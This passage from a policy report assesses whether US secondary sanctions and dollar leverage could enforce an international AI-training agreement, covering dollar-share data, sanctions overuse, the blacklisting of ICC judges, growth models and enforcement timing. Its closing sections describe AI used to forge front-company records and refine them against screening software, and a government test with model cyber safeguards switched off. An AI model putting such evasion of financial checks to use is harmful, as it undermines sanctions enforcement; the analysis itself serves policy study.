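The dollar's share of SWIFT payments has risen in the last few years, but part of the rise may come from changes in what SWIFT counts. In 2023 several European central banks stopped using payment messages for routine notices to banks, which cut the euro traffic SWIFT counted by 15% in six months. Sanctions can have a similar effect. If a Russian bank leaves SWIFT and makes its yuan payments another way, those payments drop out of the total and the dollar's share rises.

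The move away from the dollar is clearest in SWIFT's figures for trade finance, such as the letters of credit banks use to guarantee payment for a shipment. The ECB reports that the dollar's share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since before the pandemic, to 81% in March 2026. The yuan's share has risen by about as much, to 8%, and has overtaken the euro's. China's export boom explains much of this, and the dollar still finances ten times as much trade as the yuan.

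### Bonds and loans

About 60% of outstanding international bonds are in dollars, a share that has barely changed since 2016, according to Prasad. The euro is gaining among new foreign-currency bonds and loans. It made up almost 30% of them in 2025, while the dollar's share fell to around 60%.

American technology companies caused part of that shift by borrowing to pay for AI. The ECB notes that Google's parent, Alphabet, raised about €13 billion in euro bonds in 2025 and that Amazon raised €14.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A data-centre owner that lost its dollar lenders might try the same market. But many buyers of euro bonds also do business in dollars and could be afraid to lend to such an owner.

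Some borrowers issue bonds in euros and immediately swap the proceeds into dollars, so bond figures can exaggerate the move to the euro. Loans are harder to judge. Correa, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) still rank the dollar as the leading currency for international loans, but the standard data don't track the yuan separately and could miss a large rise in Chinese lending.

### Did sanctions cause the changes?

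The best evidence of a move away from the dollar after sanctions comes from trade. Boz and colleagues cite Berthou (2023), who found that French exporters reduced their use of dollar invoices after the United States sanctioned Russia in 2014. Chupilkin and colleagues (2023) found in Russian customs records that the yuan's share of Russia's import invoices rose from about 3% to about 20% during 2022. That is a large effect, but Russia had lost access to much of the Western banking system, and countries that only fear sanctions have less reason to change.

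Boz and colleagues looked for a wider effect by comparing countries' currency choices with how close they were politically to the United States. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, countries that moved away politically from the United States have tended to use fewer dollars and more yuan or local currency. This is a correlation, and these countries may also be trading more with China. The longer decline in dollar use among the countries least aligned with the United States came mainly from a few economies, above all Russia. They found no systematic evidence that government efforts to sell oil in other currencies had worked.

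*Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023) finds that gold's share of central bank reserves tends to rise after the United States, Britain, the European Union or Japan imposes financial sanctions. The link seems stronger when several of them act together, plausibly because the target can't avoid the sanctions by switching from dollars to euros. But sanctions often accompany wars and crises, when gold is attractive anyway.

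The ECB finds that the biggest buyers of gold since 2022 tend to face a higher risk of conflict. China bought over 350 tonnes and Poland 320. Poland is an American ally with little reason to fear American sanctions. It is probably worried about Russia, so planners shouldn't treat every purchase of gold as a sign that the buyer is moving away from the dollar.

There are several other reasons for central banks to hold fewer dollars:

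- Interest rates make other currencies more attractive. Central banks bought yen assets in 2025 as the yield on long-term Japanese government bonds doubled from 1% to 2%.
- They sell dollars to support their own currencies, as China did with about $1 trillion of reserves in 2014–16. In March 2026, after war broke out with Iran, US government bonds held at the New York Fed for foreign official institutions fell by $82 billion.
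- American policy can make dollar assets look riskier. After the April 2025 tariffs the dollar fell while yields on US government bonds rose, whereas investors normally buy both in a crisis. Prasad also points to rising federal debt and threats to the Federal Reserve's independence.

Surveys of central banks give mixed evidence of a move away from the dollar. According to the ECB, more than two-thirds of the central banks that considered geopolitical risk had not changed the currencies they invested in. But a survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds found for the first time that more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them (Mann (2026), in *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*).

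Sanctions have clearly pushed Russia away from the dollar and have probably encouraged some gold buying. They have not yet caused a broad move out of dollars, mainly, Prasad thinks, because there is no good alternative. A broad move could happen faster than the long-term trends suggest. British companies quickly switched much of their trade from pound to dollar invoices after the 2016 Brexit vote. In 2023, a currency-swap agreement with China's central bank led Argentina, which was short of dollars, to sharply increase its use of yuan to pay for Chinese goods.

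### What to watch

The most useful measures show whether commercial banks and companies could manage without dollars. Correspondent accounts are the most useful of these, followed by settlement, invoicing and borrowing. Central bank reserves are less useful because a central bank could sell all its dollars while the country's commercial banks still needed accounts in New York.

If half of a bank's dollar customers could easily use another currency, the threat of secondary sanctions would be much weaker. The bank in the first example would stand to lose $200 million instead of $400 million, so the chance of punishment needed to make it comply would rise from 5% to 10%.

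The warning levels below are rough judgements, set cautiously because American power falls faster than the dollar's market share. Only the 13% level for invoicing is calculated. The countries with yuan data buy about 13% of their imports from China, so a higher yuan share would mean they were also using the yuan to trade with other countries.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change that would weaken the threat |
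|---|---|---|
| Banks in emerging and developing economies with a yuan correspondent | 34% | Above 60% |
| Imports invoiced in yuan | 1.5% in 2023 | 5% as an early warning; above 13% as a serious one |
| Dollar's share of trade finance on SWIFT | 81% | Below 70%, which would take about ten years at the recent pace |
| Share of yuan trading that is against the dollar | About 95% | Below 75% |
| Dollar's share of international bonds | About 60% | Below 50% for several years |
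| Dollar's share of reserves, adjusted for exchange rates | About 57% | A fall of 5 points in two years, and only if the other measures fall too |

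## Limiting overuse and the resentment it causes

The threat of American sanctions works if banks fear it, but an AI agreement also needs governments to sign it. Many governments think the United States uses sanctions too often, and some think it has no right to use them at all.

### How much the United States uses sanctions

OFAC's lists named 912 parties in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*. Between those years, OFAC added over 12,000 names and removed nearly 3,000. *US Treasury Cuts Outdated Sanctions, Reshaping Financial Compliance* (Miller, 2026) puts the main blacklist at over 17,000 entries in May 2026. Entries can be ships and aircraft as well as people and companies, so this figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

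The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts new names each year, excluding ships and aircraft. The figures come from the 2023 and 2026 editions of its *Sanctions by the Numbers*.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names added to the main blacklist | 743 | 2,275 | 3,135 | 1,764 |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounted for 1,698 of the names added in 2022, and therefore for most of the jump. The compliance company Castellum's *2025 Sanctions Year in Review* counts 2,223 new American sanctions in 2025, a quarter more than CNAS does, although their counts for 2024 are nearly the same. OFAC blacklisted many tankers in 2025, which may explain the gap.

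Third countries have more reason to resent some listings than others. In 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted 612 people and organisations for reasons related to Iran, and CNAS counts 470 of them as non-Iranian. CNAS assigns companies to countries by address, so some of the 470 were probably Iranian front companies.

The share of countries under American sanctions depends on the definition. About two dozen OFAC programmes target a particular country or region, which would be roughly one country in eight. The Washington Post put the share at a third in 2024 by including any country where the United States had penalised people or organisations. Castellum reports that 125 countries had new listings in 2025, but that figure covers sanctions by every government.

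### The legal objection

Opponents call these sanctions "unilateral coercive measures" and argue that the UN Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions, and that a state that acts alone to change another's policies is interfering in its internal affairs. The UN General Assembly has backed versions of this view for decades. The votes on the Cuba embargo below come from Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026). The other votes come from UN records, including the UN General Assembly's *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures* (1999) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

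| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and unilateral measures, 1999 | 109 | 48 | 7 |
| Economic coercion of developing countries, 2023 | 128 | 8 | 43 |
| Economic coercion of developing countries, 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |
| International day against unilateral measures, 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| US embargo on Cuba, 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| US embargo on Cuba, 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
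| US embargo on Cuba, 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

These resolutions are not binding, and the votes partly reflect diplomatic pressure. Support for Cuba fell by 35 votes in 2026 after an American lobbying campaign, noted in the headline of the Dominican Republic Post's *UN votes to condemn embargo of Cuba despite US lobbying push* (2026).

The legal case against primary sanctions is fairly weak. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat American trade restrictions on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. Secondary sanctions are harder to defend because they punish dealings between foreigners outside American territory. The European Union imposes its own sanctions but uses its blocking statute to counter American sanctions that reach European companies.

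On October 1, 2026, China spoke at the UN for 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that they blamed secondary sanctions and over-compliance for worsening humanitarian problems. China had used economic pressure itself a year earlier, when it restricted rare-earth exports in response to new American export controls. That makes it a poor advocate for a rule against unilateral coercive measures, but such a rule could still be right.

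### Harm to civilians and lawful customers

Cuba's foreign minister told the General Assembly in October 2026 that infant mortality had doubled and that the embargo was keeping out cancer medicines. The American ambassador replied that the United States had exported more than $876 million of goods to Cuba in eight months, and he blamed the country's poverty on its rulers. Neither figure measures how much of the suffering sanctions caused.

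In a 2025 study of 152 countries in The Lancet Global Health, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a range of roughly 368,000 to 761,000. Sanctioned countries are often already in crisis, and statistics can't fully separate deaths caused by the sanctions from deaths caused by the crisis. They found no clear effect from UN sanctions, perhaps because those are usually narrower.

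Banks add to the harm when they refuse lawful business to avoid any risk of sanctions. Suppose an aid charity earns a bank $50,000 a year, and the bank would lose $400 million if it lost access to dollars. By the formula used earlier, the bank should drop the charity if it sees more than a 1 in 8,000 chance that serving the charity will lead to that penalty. The charity may be innocent, but proving that could cost the bank more than it earns from the account.

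The US Treasury accepts that this is a problem. Its *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* reports complaints that businesses spend so much checking false matches that they have less left for finding serious evasion.

### Judges who lost their bank services

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigations in Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories. In 2025 the Trump administration began blacklisting the court's judges and prosecutors. YAC News' *US prepares to sanction the ICC* (2026) puts the total at 13 by September 2026, although CNAS had counted 15 in 2025 alone. Those blacklisted included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

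*Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026) describes the officials' blocked credit cards, frozen bank accounts and suspended digital services. A judge's account earns a bank even less than a charity's, so a European bank has little reason to take the risk, even if its government supports the court.

On October 9, 2026, the United States blacklisted the International Criminal Court itself and gave it and its supporters six months to respond (Anderson, 2026, *US sanctions against the ICC*). AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026) warned that the blacklisting could cripple the court. In December, Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) urged the European Union to give the court access to the European Central Bank. Three judges are suing the US government over their own listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

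An AI agreement would depend on similar officials. If its council found the United States in breach, the US government could blacklist the council's members and the inspectors who gathered the evidence. Inspectors who had seen judges blacklisted might hesitate to report what they found.

### Warnings from the Treasury

In 2016 Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar and the American financial system. *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (US Treasury, 2021) quotes him on the need to resist "the impulse to reach for sanctions too lightly". It also quotes his Republican successor, Steven Mnuchin, who worried about the long-term effect on the dollar.

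The review found that adversaries "and some allies" were already using the dollar less in cross-border payments, though partly for reasons unrelated to sanctions. It added that digital currencies and new payment systems could make sanctions less effective. Drezner similarly argues that any state that controls a hub may lose that position by abusing it.

### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of sanctions reply that predictions of flight from the dollar have gone far beyond the evidence. So far they are right about the world as a whole, though not about Russia. But Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power can fall sharply while the dollar remains dominant, so Lew's warning may have been correct but early.

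Another reply is that sanctions are an alternative to war. Treasury Secretary Bessent called them "instruments of peace" in May 2026 (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). In a 2025 commentary for Project Syndicate, Norrlöf agrees that economic pressure is preferable to missiles but expects its repeated use to split world trade into rival blocs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran supports Bessent's view. But the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, after years of sanctions on both countries. Under the MIRI draft, members must normally try sanctions before using force, so sanctions might only delay the use of force.

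States that object often comply anyway. Egypt joined China's statement at the UN nine days after its state-owned Banque Misr agreed to give up the Emirati branches that FinCEN had threatened. This is good evidence that sanctions can work on a bank despite resentment, but much weaker evidence that a resentful government would sign a treaty that gave Washington another reason to use sanctions.

### Making AI sanctions more acceptable

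The 2021 review recommended that sanctions have a clear objective, involve allies, limit harm to others and be reversible where possible. American practice has often not met these standards. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that OFAC did not remove 33 Iraqi entries dating from 1991 and 1992 until July 2026. It removed 160 outdated targets, about 1% of the blacklist, in two rounds that year.

An AI agreement could do better, but each improvement would cost some speed or force.

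If the agreement's members had to authorise sanctions, no member could easily call them unlawful. Non-members could still object, and only the Security Council, where five states have a veto, could bind them. Authorisation also takes time, and a short training run could finish before it was granted. A compromise would let any three members halt chip deliveries at once. The halt would lapse after 30 days unless a majority confirmed it, so a wrongly accused buyer would lose a month at most.

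Publishing the evidence would help foreign banks and governments trust a finding, but it could also reveal to the violator how investigators caught it. The council could show secret evidence to an independent panel and publish the panel's conclusions. That would add days or weeks, and the United States would have to share intelligence with foreigners. Targets also need a way to appeal. Since June 2026, people and companies on OFAC's lists have been able to use an online portal to request removal and some of the information behind their listing, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

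Narrow sanctions would name the forbidden data centre, its owner and its suppliers, and leave the rest of the country's technology sector alone. They would put less pressure on the violator's leaders than broad sanctions, so they are better suited to cutting off the data centre's supplies than to persuading the leaders to comply. They also need more investigators, because the violator can move its orders to a new front company.

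Exemptions for food, medicine and aid would weaken the sanctions only slightly, but banks may refuse exempt payments anyway. The council should therefore arrange for particular banks to handle these payments and get them written assurances from the Treasury. AI safety research is harder to exempt because it uses the same chips as forbidden training. Each laboratory could be allowed up to 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for uninspected clusters. But 625 such laboratories would together have 10,000 chips, so the exemption would need a national cap and a ban on pooling.

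The council might require a violator to meet three conditions for lifting sanctions: shut the cluster down, move the chips to an inspected site and accept a year of inspections. The sanctioning states could not ask for more later, and the violator might do only the minimum.

Expiry dates would stop sanctions from lingering, but a violator might try to wait the sanctions out. Governments that impose sanctions can also get around the expiry dates. When an order on Hong Kong lapsed in July 2026, OFAC took 48 people off its main blacklist and put 39 of them on a milder list, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026).

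Sanctions could give third parties time to stop dealing with the violator before any penalty. *Join new Iran sanctions or leave the dollar system* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Bessent offered such a "cure period" in August 2026, asking why he would want to "blow up the global financial system." A cure period would be reasonable for a hospital that used the violator's AI services, but not for a chip supplier.

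### If the United States is the violator

None of these changes removes the basic unfairness that the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, would never face the agreement's strongest financial penalty.

Other members would have some leverage over the United States through the chip supply. The Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying or servicing chipmaking machines there, and Taiwan and South Korea could withhold processors and memory. This might slow an American project over several years, but it would not switch off chips already in American data centres. Washington could threaten the suppliers' banks, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

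The United States could offer a deposit that other members would keep if the council found it in breach. The million-chip programme described earlier would cost about $49 billion, so the deposit would have to be at least that large to deter a breach. Even then, a government set on building superintelligence might accept the loss.

A more useful concession would be an American law that barred sanctions on the council's staff and on anyone carrying out its decisions. Unlike an executive order, it would bind later presidents until Congress repealed it. The council should also keep money in several currencies at banks with little American business.

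China might still insist on the right to leave the agreement quickly if the United States broke it. That right would give Washington a reason to comply that did not depend on the dollar, since cheating would free its main rival to resume training. It would also make the agreement easier to destroy, because China could use a disputed finding of a US violation as an excuse to leave.

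## Whether financial leverage would last in an economy transformed by AI

The members of an AI agreement might have to enforce it for decades while AI changed the world economy. Secondary sanctions would keep working only if foreigners still needed dollars, if a violator still needed what foreigners sell, and if the pressure took effect before the violator finished the prohibited work. The dollar's long history provides evidence about the first condition, but the other two depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet, so much of what follows is conjecture.

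### Would foreigners still need dollars?

Network effects are the best reason to expect financial leverage to last in an economy transformed by AI. Better AI gives a bank no obvious reason to stop using the dollar while the banks it deals with still use it.

The AI boom also creates new business in dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI development takes a great deal of capital. American technology companies raise much of it in dollars, although they have begun to borrow in euros too. Foreign investors who buy their dollar bonds will receive interest in dollars for years. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists technology exports among the Trump administration's routes to American dominance in AI. If foreign companies come to depend on American models and cloud services, they will probably need dollars to pay for them.

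AI agents that buy things for their users might pay with dollar stablecoins rather than bank transfers because stablecoins work at any hour and suit small payments. That would keep the dollar in use while moving payments away from the New York banks that screen them.

AI agents could also make it easier to leave the dollar. A company treasurer may stick with a familiar currency to save trouble, but software can compare ten currencies for every payment. In the formula used earlier, a state that controls 80% of foreign financial services can make them 7.9 times as expensive by withdrawing its share, if the elasticity of substitution is 1.78. If AI tools raised the elasticity to 3, withdrawal would make the services only 2.2 times as expensive. Nobody has measured whether AI has this effect.

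A crash in AI shares and bonds could strengthen the dollar if investors blamed a few companies, or weaken it if they blamed American policy. In the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought dollars even though the crisis began in the United States, and the Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion. But the dollar fell after the American tariffs of April 2025.

AI should also make new payment systems cheaper to build, but this probably matters less than it seems, because fear of American penalties would still limit systems such as mBridge. A bloc of countries that relied on Chinese AI and paid for it in yuan would be a bigger threat to the dollar, because its banks would have less American business to lose.

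### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and are absent from newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets that week.

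Payment systems use cryptography to prove who sent an instruction and to stop outsiders from reading it. If a criminal could forge a message from an Indian bank, that bank's correspondent bank in New York might pay the wrong person. The announcement doesn't show that anyone can do this, so the effects on dollar leverage depend on facts that are still secret.

If the flaws do affect payments, banks will probably recover faster than bitcoin. SWIFT or the Federal Reserve can set a deadline for members to upgrade. Bitcoin's users would have to agree on new software, and owners would have to move their coins to safer wallets. Stablecoins fall in between, since an issuer can replace stolen tokens but depends on a blockchain it may not control. CIPS has a central operator too, so the dollar would not necessarily gain on the yuan. China has its own encryption standards, but nobody can tell from the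 announcement whether they are safe.

The weaknesses might even help American investigators for a while, because agencies that could read CIPS messages would be more likely to discover a bank's dealings with a violator. This advantage would disappear once China replaced the weak cryptography. Chinese researchers could also find the same flaws and use them against American banks.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, but they gave no date for banks. The threat of losing dollar access will weaken if banks stop trusting dollar payments, so a planner should ask the main payment networks when they will finish.

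### Could a violator grow without the rest of the world?

Today's economies tend to grow at a roughly steady percentage rate, which keeps their relative sizes similar. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores what would happen if AI could do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to invest. The bigger economy would grow faster, following

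Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at initial rates of 30% and 20% a year. The larger has 86% of world output after three years and nearly all of it after three years and four months. The formula then gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real economy's growth.

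Forethought considers the objection that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others if they stayed together. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If its share grew as much as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%.

No country makes everything it needs, and chips are the clearest example. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. At the historical pace, with output doubling about every 30 years, a country would need almost 48 years to recover. If output doubled every year, it would need 19 months. Recovering from a sanction that cut a violator's output by 10% would take more than four years at the historical pace but only eight weeks at the faster one. The violator's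 leaders might regard such sanctions as a minor setback, unless the sanctions also slowed growth by cutting off chips or machinery.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The objection it finds most convincing is that other countries could copy that technology. It also expects the leader to trade heavily, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. If so, other countries would still have a lot to withhold from a violator.

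An AI agreement complicates this argument because the countries that obey it would be holding back their own AI. Suppose a violator's output doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. A violator that starts with 20% of world output would pass the rest of the world combined in about two years, and one that starts with 1% would take about seven. Sanctions would therefore have more time to work against a small state, which would also depend more on imports. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation with a big enough lead could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

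### What an economic model adds

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower to test when an early AI lead becomes permanent. The gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware can widen one another. More use teaches developers how to improve the technology and brings in income that pays for more hardware. Copying and catch-up investment tend to narrow the gaps.

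Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the follower tended to catch up. Of the simulations with a 100-fold gap, 96% involved AI that sped up its own improvement, but the others reached that gap through reinvestment and learning alone.

He then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" meant limiting the leader's technology and hardware, and "ecosystem containment" meant discouraging its foreign customers. The table shows how often each response prevented the 100-fold gap.

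| Response | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Planners should therefore use secondary sanctions to stop a violator's suppliers before using them to scare away its customers. Acting earlier also helped with self-improving AI, where strong denial worked in about 25% of cases if it began early. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, but his results support this less well when AI does not improve itself. In those cases, strong denial worked almost equally well at any fairly early date, and making denial stronger helped a great deal.

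These percentages are not forecasts. Sytsma drew assumptions evenly from wide ranges, including some with no historical precedent, and the last column covers only about 80 simulations. The model also leaves out trade in goods, which a sanctions planner would most want to restrict.

### Chips, machines and electricity as rival chokepoints

A violator that could manage without dollars might still need foreign chips. Farrell and Newman argue in their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy* that other states have begun to use economic chokepoints against the United States, as it has long done to them. They date this change to the framework deal the United States made with China in June 2025, after Chinese limits on rare-earth exports had hurt American manufacturers.

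The AI supply chain has several possible chokepoints, none of which works quite like the dollar:

| Chokepoint | Who could close it | How soon a violator would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar payments | The United States | Days for a bank, longer for a project that has already paid |
| AI chips | The United States, Taiwan and South Korea | At the next delivery; installed chips keep running |
| Chipmaking machines | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Months or years, as machines need parts and service |
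| Electricity | The government where the data centre is | At once |

Electricity would be the quickest to cut, but the violator usually controls its own supply. Chips and chipmaking machines are harder to replace than dollars, so they are the better place to apply pressure. But restricting them requires several governments to cooperate, and those governments may want something in return.

A newsletter article from Forethought describes how allies could use this against the United States. It suggests that countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan demand access to the best American AI and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if they don't get it. They could later ask for a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise. The article concedes that selling to China is well outside current political debate, and that allies would lose leverage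 as the United States pulled ahead. This suggests that members of an AI agreement should settle the terms of chip supply at the start.

Financial leverage would still matter if chips became the main chokepoint, because the threat of losing dollar access helps keep brokers and server makers from selling to a violator. But a violator with much better AI could offer them something more valuable than money. If the violator in the Malaysian example also offered the data-centre owner AI services worth $265 million, the chance of punishment needed to make the owner comply would rise from 9% to 75%.

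The sanctioning states could also offer access to AI or threaten to withdraw it. If foreign banks and manufacturers come to rely on American AI, they might fear losing it more than losing their dollar accounts. Threatening to cut off access would be a new kind of secondary sanction, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere.

### Sanctions and AI on the same calendar

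In the second Iran campaign, oil exports kept falling for a year. International Energy Agency figures carried by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, imply that Iran exported about 2.8 million barrels a day in May 2018. A year later it exported about 400,000, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Iran's May crude exports slide to 400,000 bpd* (2019). That is a fall of about 85%, though the second figure may leave out condensate.

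AI developers have moved faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes about half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart.

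| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 2012: from signing the law on Iran's central bank to the low point in oil exports | 7 months |
| 2018: from Trump's announcement to a fall of about 30% from the June peak | 4 months |
| 2018–19: from the announcement to a fall of about 85% | 12 months |
| 2025–26: from a 5-hour to a 12-hour time horizon | 2.5 months |
| 2026: from the first AI success against a small, weakly defended test network to success against a much harder one | Under 8 months |

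The last row comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, which switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at the harder network, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

The time-horizon figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had too few long tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The speed of improvement is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though an error in the human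 times could more than double or halve the horizons.

From 2019 to 2025, AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the recent pace may be faster. At the seven-month pace, they would double in less time than Iran's oil exports took to reach their 2012 low, and more than triple in the year it took exports to fall in 2018–19. But a violator cut off from foreign chips and researchers might not keep up with the leading companies, and sanctions could start without the long grace period that buyers of Iranian oil received.

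### A six-month violation and a three-year one

Suppose one violator needs six months to build and use a forbidden cluster, and another needs three years. Each wants its chips delivered at a steady rate, and inspectors discover each project after two months. In a slow response, suppliers cut deliveries evenly over a year to 15% of the original rate, much as Iran's oil exports fell after May 2018. In a prepared response, governments have agreed on the sanctions order in advance, and deliveries drop to 15% on the day of discovery.

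A violator short of chips can wait for better methods to make up for the shortage. At the pace of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, one with a third of its planned chips would wait about a year.

| Violation and response | Planned chips delivered | Wait for better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, slow response | 91% | 1 month |
| Six months, prepared response | 43% | 9 months |
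| Three years, slow response | 34% | 12 months |
| Three years, prepared response | 20% | 18 months |

Sanctions that followed the Iran timetable would barely affect the six-month project. An order prepared in advance would delay it almost as much as a slow one would delay the three-year project. Even in the best case, sanctions would delay a project by only a year and a half, so members would need to use that time for negotiation, inspections or some stronger measure.

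The delay also depends on how heavily AI research relies on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether researchers' work could replace computing power. One version of its model implied that it could. Another, which allowed for the growing size of the best models, implied that researchers need more computing power to make full use of their work. If the second version is right, cutting off chips would also slow the violator's work on better methods, making the delay longer.

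Automated research could shorten these waits. Sytsma uses estimates by Eth and Davidson that it might speed up software progress by a factor of three to six. If progress were four times as fast as usual, the nine-month wait in the table would shrink to about ten weeks.

### Automated investigators and automated forgers

AI could speed up sanctions enforcement by checking far more payments than people can. Suppose banks handle a million trade payments, of which 100 are for smuggled chips. A screening program catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of innocent payments, or about 10,000. If each flagged payment takes an hour to check, five people would need a year to check them all. AI agents that could compare invoices, company registers and shipping records might do it in a day or two. They could also look for front companies that share phone numbers or managers, as investigators of Iran's exchange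 houses do now.

The same AI tools would also help a violator. AI can give a new front company a convincing website, years of emails and an invoice that matches every shipping document, which would hide many of the usual warning signs. A forger could also test the papers on commercial screening software and rewrite them until they passed. If this cut the share of chip payments the program catches from 90% to 50%, another 40 out of 100 would get through.

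No good public evidence shows whether AI would help investigators or violators more. Investigators would probably do better by relying less on documents from customers and more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as server serial numbers, power use and inspections of the building where the chips are supposed to be. AISI's results suggest that intelligence agencies could also use AI to break into a front company's computers and copy its accounts. A violator could use similar models to attack a bank or alter its records.

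OFAC took more than a year to blacklist Shuqun. AI might find a company like it within days, but officials would still have to check the evidence and decide whether to risk a diplomatic dispute.

The agreement could also put investigators at a growing disadvantage. If members obeyed a cap on training and the violator did not, the violator's forgers would eventually have better AI than the banks trying to catch them.
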